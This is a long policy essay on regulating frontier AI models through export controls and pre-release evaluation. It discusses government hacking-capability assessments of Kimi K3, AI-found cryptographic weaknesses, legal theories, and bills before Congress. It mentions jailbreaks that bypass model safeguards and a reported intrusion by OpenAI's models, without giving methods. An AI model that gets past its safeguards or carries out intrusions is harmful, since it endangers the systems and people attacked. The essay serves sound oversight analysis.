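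An alarming result on one kind of test may leave the other questions open. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons. A specialist in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons exports, then judged whether the answers contained information that ITAR would probably control. Every model answered straightforward questions with such information in at least one category. But nobody built anything from the answers, so the tests don't show that the information was accurate or would have helped a weapons maker. Finding out whether a particular army plans to use a model takes intelligence work, because no test of the model can reveal that.

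### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The plan gave governments at most 11 days to assess the model before anyone could download it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

The two institutes reported results from two hacking tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Reaching the faulty code and crashing the program are early milestones. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

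The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers gave K3 initial access to the network and ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. They compared K3 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, and with the leading closed American models.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
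|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post story, and GLM-5.2's zero comes from The Decoder, a technology news site.

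K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and far behind the American models, but the exact size of the gap is less certain. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. An attacker with many such browser flaws to try might be satisfied with taking full control through one in fifty, and a model with that success rate would still score zero out of 41 more than 40% of the time.

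UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so its overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The simulated network was deliberately built with a way in, and it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed adds that the 32 steps in the simulation are not equal units of work, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean that K3 did about half the work.

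The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore compares K3, roughly as an attacker would find it, with versions of the American models that an ordinary attacker can't get. A foreign hacker might get more help from K3 than from a hosted American model that scores twice as high, as long as the American model's safeguards hold. If they fail, the hacker can get the full advantage shown in the table by using the American model instead.

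A restriction could thus deny foreigners some abilities but not others. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had initial access. After 27 July no American export control could keep that ability from anyone with the hardware to run the model. Users of open models were still largely unable to produce complete browser exploits, which supports officials' claim in June that Mythos had no equivalent, but doesn't support restricting Fable 5 over the minor flaws in Amazon's report.

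### Measuring foreign availability in months

A score gap is hard to turn into policy, so UK AISI also measured how many months open models trail closed ones. It matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks such as The Last Ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

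If that lag persists, a control on a hosted American model can keep its hacking ability from foreigners for about four to seven months. That is less than the United States used to take to write agreed Wassenaar changes into its regulations, and much less than the 1.05 years assumed in Commey's model for sophisticated adversaries to find a substitute.

Findings about availability can become outdated within weeks. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on an older Chinese model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's June letter. K3 overtook it 33 days later. Officials who had carefully surveyed foreign models in early June would have had to repeat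 the work twice by mid-July.

Price matters too, because an attacker can make up for a low success rate with more attempts. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. V4-Pro was weaker on the simulated network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

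The institute warned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The lag also gives no information about models that a foreign government keeps secret.

Foreign supply may also depend on American exports. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 trailed so far behind in exploit development. A plausible reason is that a developer who trains on an American model's answers won't learn much about exploits if American safeguards block those answers. If so, stronger safeguards would delay foreign substitutes, and counting the substitutes already on the market would understate what American developers can still withhold.

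### Discoveries that no test can anticipate

ExploitBench can grade a model because people have already found the 41 flaws. Nobody can write a test question about a discovery that hasn't been made yet. Officials can measure whether a model is good at mathematics, but they won't know which theorem it will prove next, or whether somebody's security depends on that theorem being false.

Cryptography has become the clearest case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that had fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

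On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of much of the planned defence against quantum computers, with results from an internal Claude model. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack didn't break the American standards but expected it to improve. A government that had stopped this research would have prevented the three reassuring results as well as the attack, and it couldn't have known in advance how many of each there would be.

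Unpublished results worried officials more. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times report of 3 December that the NSA had asked the two companies to halt such work. The agency reportedly wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies hadn't broken current encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

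It is unclear whether all the companies paused. OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that they had independently found weaknesses in some current encryption, which posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the new quantum-resistant standards. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Export controls were poorly suited to the job, whatever the agency asked for. The models were internal and the research took place inside American companies, so there was no export to license except when foreign employees saw controlled results. The controls also create an incentive to publish dangerous findings, because they exclude research that a company intends to publish. A laboratory that responsibly withholds such a finding may have to check which of its own engineers are allowed to read it, a duty it could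 usually avoid by posting the finding online.

The results also limit what officials can conclude from an earlier evaluation. If they had tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills in the spring and cleared it for export, they would have cleared a model that later helped to weaken a signature scheme. That isn't necessarily a reason to refuse clearance, since the researchers published the weakness and defenders can now avoid it. But officials can base a clearance only on what they know at the time, so they would need a way to reopen it.

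### Weights, hosted access and outputs

Export law was written for things that one party sends to another. SIPRI observes that the standards of the international export control regimes are open to interpretation for AI models, and that many governments are unsure how to apply them. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on the dangerous content it can produce, and on any access to the running model.

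| What the foreigner receives | Does American law treat it as an export? | Can the provider stop it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: a complete working copy | Yes, but published weights are generally outside the EAR | No |
| Hosted access: answers for as long as access lasts | Disputed | Yes |
| Outputs: a particular text or program | Arguably, if it contains controlled technology | Not after delivery |

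Export law fits model weights best, because exporting them means sending a file abroad. But the weights of a hosted model stay on its developer's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign engineers who work with the weights, not ordinary customers. The June letter went much further because it covered every foreign user.

The Harvard Law Review essay sets out the case that using a hosted model isn't an export. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. War on the Rocks makes the related point that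 when customers abroad use a hosted model, the software never leaves the country.

The House of Representatives gave this reading some support in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law doesn't cover such access. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about what existing law covers.

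The government's best reply is that access to a model can eventually transfer, through distillation, much of the ability that a control on weights would protect. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to compiled object code. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't amount to a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

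The analogy works for foreigners inside the United States but not for those abroad, because sending controlled object code to another country is still an export. A better answer is that distillation produces a different model with some of the same skills, without revealing the original model's technology. Distillation also takes a great many queries, so a provider can look for it and block the accounts responsible. The risk of distillation is a good reason to monitor heavy users, but a weak one for treating a single question from a foreign user as an export.

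### Treating the answer as the export

The government could instead argue that some answers are controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology doesn't depend on who or what produced the information. If a model gives a user abroad controlled instructions for making a missile part, controlled information has crossed the border, and nobody needs to decide whether the model was released.

Just Security makes the fullest case for this theory. It argues that the exporter would be the company that developed the model and gave the user access, because that company decides which safeguards to install and who can use the model. Civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on fault, so a company might be liable even when a user tricked its model. The exclusion for published information wouldn't always protect the company either, because a reply to one customer isn't a publication,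 and a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published.

The theory is sound for a single answer but very hard to apply to millions of them. Specialists may need hours to decide whether one document contains controlled technology, and the result also depends on the reader's nationality and location. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about both. If developers blocked every topic that might produce controlled information, their models would become much less useful to engineers and students, and customers could switch to Chinese models without such limits.

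Developers can do more to control what their own staff obtain from AI models. Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones, so a foreign employee might accidentally receive controlled technology from one. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence companies already use, with logs of what employees ask the models and checks on who has access.

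The theory doesn't justify the June letter, though. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter restricted two whole models and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make. Most answers from Fable 5 had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access needs a different justification, that the safeguards can't reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal question then depends on a safeguard evaluation whose results the two sides disputed.

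An access ban can also fail to keep dangerous answers from reaching foreigners. The R Street Institute notes that nothing in the June letter stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the reply to a foreigner. If the reply contained controlled technology, forwarding it could already be an illegal export under the ordinary rules. So a control on outputs would cover this kind of forwarding, at least on paper.

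### The exemption for informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a US sanctions law, lets the President restrict foreign transactions during a national emergency. However, its Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), bars controls on "informational materials", such as books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the EAR lack this limit.

That is too simple for controls under Section 1758. Under its subsection (b)(4)(A)(i), as printed in the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary "may not control under this subsection the export of any technology" described in section 1702(b), which includes the Berman Amendment. The same subsection contains the power to impose interim controls, which the Commerce Department cited in its June letter, so the exemption applies to the authority on which the department relied.

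It is less clear how much this would have helped Anthropic, because a court would first have to decide whether a model, or access to one, counts as informational material. Legion LegalTech raised the argument in its lawsuit, which ended without a ruling. A written answer about contract law resembles a page from a book much more closely than an agent that breaks into a network does.

A court would also be wary of reading the exemption too broadly. Nearly everything the EAR define as technology is information, so if all information were exempt, Section 1758 would both require the government to control technologies and forbid it to. The Berman Amendment has its own exception for exports controlled under parts of the Export Administration Act of 1979, but ECRA repealed most of that act, so the exception's present scope is uncertain.

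A challenger who won this point completely would still have removed only one of the letter's two legal bases. The bar applies to controls "under this subsection", but the department had also relied on its catch-all rule for military intelligence. The challenger would have needed other arguments against that rule.

The constitutional protection of speech would raise a separate difficulty under any statute the government used. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

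### When the weights are public

Export controls lose most of their effect once a developer publishes a model's weights, partly because the EAR generally exclude published information. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that even Fable 5 might qualify for that exclusion as widely disseminated software. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because if customers never receive the software, Anthropic hasn't disseminated it.

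The practical reason is stronger. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its users, repair its safeguards and withdraw access, which makes supervised release attractive. UK AISI stresses that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. According to the American Action Forum, Reuters found that research institutions linked to the Chinese military had used Meta's published Llama model to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. The institutions needed neither Meta's permission nor a licence to use the model.

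Publishing model weights also helps defenders. Organisations can run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential data to its developer, and no foreign government can switch it off. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the intrusion by OpenAI's models in July. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, compared with less than 2% of the service's traffic in late 2024. An American rule against publishing weights would not affect those models.

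Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one for an American model is the moment before publication. BIS would have to change its rules, but there is a precedent in some encryption software, which stays under control even after publication. Officials would also need to evaluate the model before the developer posted it, and the K3 assessment shows how little evaluation can be done in a week.

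Limiting access to hardware could also restrict who can run K3, but only partly. Stored at four bits each, K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Serving thousands of users takes far more chips, but a small hacking group could manage with a few dozen, well below the equivalent of about 760 H100s at which the November 2026 rule on data centres starts to apply.

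The law can also apply to people who help others use a published model. The ban on Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction covers companies as well as individuals, as CSET points out. An American cloud company that knowingly ran K3 for a foreign missile programme would therefore break the law. But the programme could avoid the ban by running K3 on its own chips without American help.

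## Proposals that tie a restriction to an evaluation

Since June 2026, politicians and policy researchers have proposed several ways to regulate the most advanced AI models without treating them as exports. Most of these proposals tie restriction to evaluation, so governments don't have to choose which comes first. For example, a restriction might start when a test does, or expire if the test produces no finding.

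The designs differ on four points:

- who bears the burden of proof, meaning whether the government has to show that a model is dangerous or the developer has to show that it is safe;
- what standard of evidence applies;
- how long a restriction lasts if nobody makes a finding;
- who reviews the decision.

The June letter to Anthropic did poorly on all four. The company had to satisfy officials, who published no standard and set no end date, and no outside body reviewed their decision.

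Who bears the burden of proof depends largely on what happens when nobody makes a finding. The government bears it if the restriction then lapses, and the developer bears it if a model has to stay off the market until officials approve it.

### A review agency with deadlines

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) asked Congress for an independent agency to review frontier models and a new legal power to act on its findings. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, treats these as separate problems. If officials have an evaluator but no legal power designed for acting on its findings, they use unsuitable powers instead. Without an evaluator, they impose restrictions that no tested evidence supports.

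The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release, have outside experts validate the results and put its findings in writing. If it learned of a credible and acute threat, it could conduct a 72-hour emergency review. It could then issue a temporary order, but it would have to get independent validation and produce a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and courts could review the result.

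Rasser also wanted the agency to have options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model.

| What the agency finds | What it can require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release on conditions, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
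| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review, escalation to other agencies |

In June, Anthropic and the government would have disagreed about which row applied. Anthropic said Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak, which would require a patch, while the administration said the jailbreak gave users the full hacking abilities of Mythos, which would require at least temporary restrictions. The agency would have had 72 hours to find out how far the jailbreak went. Rasser describes this as triage of a single claim, which reviewers could check against the results of their pre-release test. That seems feasible, since the NSA took only about a day to conclude that users could get past the safeguards. The missing step was to compare the capabilities users gained with those of Mythos.

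Rasser's emergency procedure would not necessarily have been faster, since it allows up to 33 days and the June control lasted 18. It would probably have produced a narrower order and a public explanation of it.

The model would also have stayed available during the 72-hour review, because the temporary order comes only afterwards. That is acceptable for a minor flaw, but an attacker could use a major one to do serious damage in three days. An agency would probably need the power to impose a very short pause based on weaker evidence.

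The lapse rule has a similar weakness. Unlike an open-ended letter, it gives officials a reason to finish their work, but it also applies when they have worked hard and the evidence is still inconclusive. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous item does harm of 1,000 and releasing any item brings a later benefit of 100. If the deadline arrives without an answer, officials should release the item only if its chance of being dangerous is below 10%. Most models in routine review probably fall below that kind of threshold. A model under an emergency order may not, because somebody has already produced a specific and credible warning about it.

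If an emergency order lapses too early, the damage is limited when the model is hosted, but nobody can undo the mistake if the developer publishes the weights that day. Congress could let a court extend the order once if the agency shows what it still has to test and why the results matter.

### Thirty staff

Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which had roughly 30 staff in July 2026 and had received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser estimates that this is around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. CAISI had nevertheless carried out more than 40 evaluations, and it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

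Mandatory reviews would stretch a staff of that size. If those five companies each released six models a year that needed review, the agency would have to do 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, two or three would be under way at any time. Even if every employee were a tester, each review would get about twelve people, leaving nobody for emergencies or for foreign models such as Kimi K3.

An understaffed agency will miss deadlines, and the default rule determines who is harmed when it does. Under Rasser's rule, the model would be released without a finding, much as the export licensing system treats a department's failure to respond within 30 days as consent. If the rule instead required approval, the developer would have to wait because the agency lacked staff.

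More money would help CAISI. Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, and says other proposals call for $100 million. S&P Global reported that BIS asked Congress in 2026 to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. That $179 million increase for enforcing restrictions is more than twice the $84 million CAISI would need to find out which AI models should be restricted.

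Hiring staff for the agency may be harder than funding it, because AI companies compete for the same people. Rasser suggests exempting the agency from ordinary civil service pay rules, borrowing staff from the NSA and the national laboratories, and giving it secure computers for classified tests.

### Who might capture the agency

Critics worry that the companies under review would gain control of such an agency, or that whoever holds power would turn it against their opponents. Rasser replies that the existing system is already captured. In June, a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown, without independent validation or a public record.

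The reply is persuasive about June, but Rasser goes too far in claiming that a statutory agency must be at less risk of capture. A telephone call to a minister is a single act of influence, whereas an agency would deal with the same few companies every month, depend on them for access to models, hire from them, and lose staff to them. Influence of that kind is slower and harder for outsiders to notice.

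Rasser's safeguards address some of this. The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and its staff would face conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before taking industry jobs. Congress would fund it from general spending instead of industry fees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review its work, and the agency would close unless Congress renewed it.

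Rasser also wants several accredited evaluators to compete. Competition could weaken the evaluations if developers choose their own evaluators, since lenient ones would attract more business. The arrangement would work better if the agency assigned the evaluators.

Political control is a more immediate problem. The Commerce Secretary can dismiss CAISI's head at will, and CAISI's remit changed with the administration. Rasser accepts that this makes it unfit to be a regulator today, and proposes fixed terms and written findings as the remedy. Written findings would probably help more, because outside experts can check them even if they distrust the person who signed them.

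### Voluntary testing with a threat behind it

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for testing models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

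The order gives the government no power to block a release, and it states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Officials keep the powers they hold under other laws, such as ECRA. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that cooperates gets no legal assurance in return.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the system. In a letter dated 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies were still asking the President to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Developers may know what standard applies to them, but outsiders can't judge whether it is sensible.

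BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that more regulation doesn't mean more national security, in effect defending voluntary testing backed by emergency powers as sufficient. This approach has the advantages of leaving harmless models unrestricted and needing no new law, and OpenAI agreed to a limited first release of GPT-5.6 without receiving a letter.

But the threat gives developers a reason to cooperate only if cooperating protects them from it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model before release, and the government still imposed an export control. The firm also questions how voluntary the review is under such a threat. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward at all.

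HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may get faster and better results by negotiating than by suing. That is probably good advice, but if every company follows it, no court will examine the government's evidence, and officials will decide case by case how much evidence is enough.

The White House added another voluntary agreement on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside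 safety auditors.

Under commitments of this kind, auditors examine the company more than the model. They might confirm that a developer followed its own testing procedures without deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. The Accord also gives the government no power to stop a model's release. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Two weeks before the signing, ARI (2026) and other groups had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and had asked for mandatory standards and independent evaluations.

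### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let officials block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed it on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version would require developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when they deploy it, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The public might therefore see the assessment only on release day. Outside organisations licensed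 by the government would check the work of the largest developers.

The July version also let officials issue a provisional emergency order on a preliminary determination, but it required a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk for a full one. Requiring stronger evidence for a stronger order would help with the first 72 hours in Rasser's scheme. Trahan's revised bill still relies on outside verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

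Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system under which developers of advanced models need approval before release. Outside organisations would also do the testing under this proposal. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the most important details are how long officials may take and what happens if they don't answer.

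The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The tests would cover internal models like the ones behind the recent cryptography results. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

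Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the bill, described its emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could halt a model without the evaluators who are supposed to advise them on whether to do so. CAISI could do some of this evaluation if Congress immediately funded more staff.

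| Design | Does evaluation precede release? | Can the government block release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | If the developer agrees | No, though export powers remain | In force |
| White House Accord | Audits of companies, without official clearance of each model | No | Signed; auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside verifiers, but no licence needed | Yes, if dangerous | Proposed in the House |
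| MONITOR Act | Yes, by outside verifiers | Yes; release needs approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, by government evaluators | Yes | Discussion draft |
| Rasser's agency | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, with a written finding | Not in any of the bills as a whole |

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends in early January 2027. Unless Congress acts unusually fast, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals.

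### Licensing and free speech

A rule that requires permission to publish a model may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

One of the main precedents is an export control case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or an academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the paper and the code were both speech.

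Model weights are a harder case, because people can read source code but nobody can read billions of learned numbers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they regard restrictions on releasing open models, or on access to hosted ones, as a form of prior restraint. Vagle's advice to include free-speech protections regardless is sensible, because a court might later decide that weights are speech and strike down a licensing system without those protections, perhaps during an emergency.

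The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The censor must bear the burden of proof, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. Rasser's design comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. A licensing system like MONITOR's would need a firm deadline and quick review by a judge, at least for developers who want to publish their weights. The judge would also have to see the evidence, which is a problem if it consists of scores on a classified NSA test.

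### Does approval cost too much time?

Requiring approval before release delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. According to R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, Trump scrapped the planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI development relative to China. Rasser shares the concern, arguing that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, and that wide use of American AI matters at least as much as technical leadership.

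Rasser argues that a 30-day review would do less harm than emergency shutdowns because it would mostly run alongside the safety testing that developers already do, companies could plan for it, and official certification might attract foreign customers. To support the last point, Rasser cites FedRAMP, a security approval for cloud services that many American agencies could reuse.

The comparison with FedRAMP is weak. Federal agencies trusted FedRAMP because their own government ran it, but a foreign ministry that fears dependence on Washington may not find an American certificate reassuring.

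The point about parallel testing is better, and the length of the review matters a great deal. Closed models lead open ones in hacking by four to seven months. If none of the review overlapped with other testing, a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day review would use up between 40% and 75%. A 30-day delay is tolerable for a few highly capable models, but it would be much less tolerable if every minor update needed its own review.

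### What would be left for export controls

Some critics of the June letter accept licensing but think export law is the wrong way to do it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that Congress should create a new power with formal tests and agreed thresholds. R Street objects on more practical grounds that export enforcement relies on checking serial numbers and visiting storage sites, and a hosted model has neither. Users can also fake their location with cheap software.

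A safety rule concerns what a model might do no matter who uses it, while an export rule concerns who receives it. If officials use an export rule to deal with a safety flaw, the rule as written does not stop American criminals from exploiting that flaw.

A new statute would not necessarily be an improvement. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than under current law. Congress would have to make sure the new power worked before removing the existing one.

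If a competent domestic evaluator existed, BIS could leave general safety to it and concentrate on foreign recipients. The United States might refuse to install a model on a rival navy's servers even if the model had passed a safety review for public release. BIS would also continue to control chips, transfers of unpublished weights and the know-how for building models. The evaluator could tell BIS what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but BIS would still need intelligence about the buyer and a current survey of foreign models.

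Shared evaluations could also make export controls more targeted. Rasser proposes that allies first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only later align their export controls. If Britain and the United States accepted each other's results, officials would have little reason to apply an emergency restriction to Britain, as the June letter did.

The two systems could still undermine each other. A statute that requires a written finding within 30 days achieves little if the Commerce Secretary can instead send an is-informed letter with no deadline. All three bills would put the new regulator in the same department as BIS, so the Secretary would control both routes and could choose the one with fewer safeguards. Congress could prevent this by making any such letter about an AI model expire after 30 days unless the evaluator has published a supporting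 finding.
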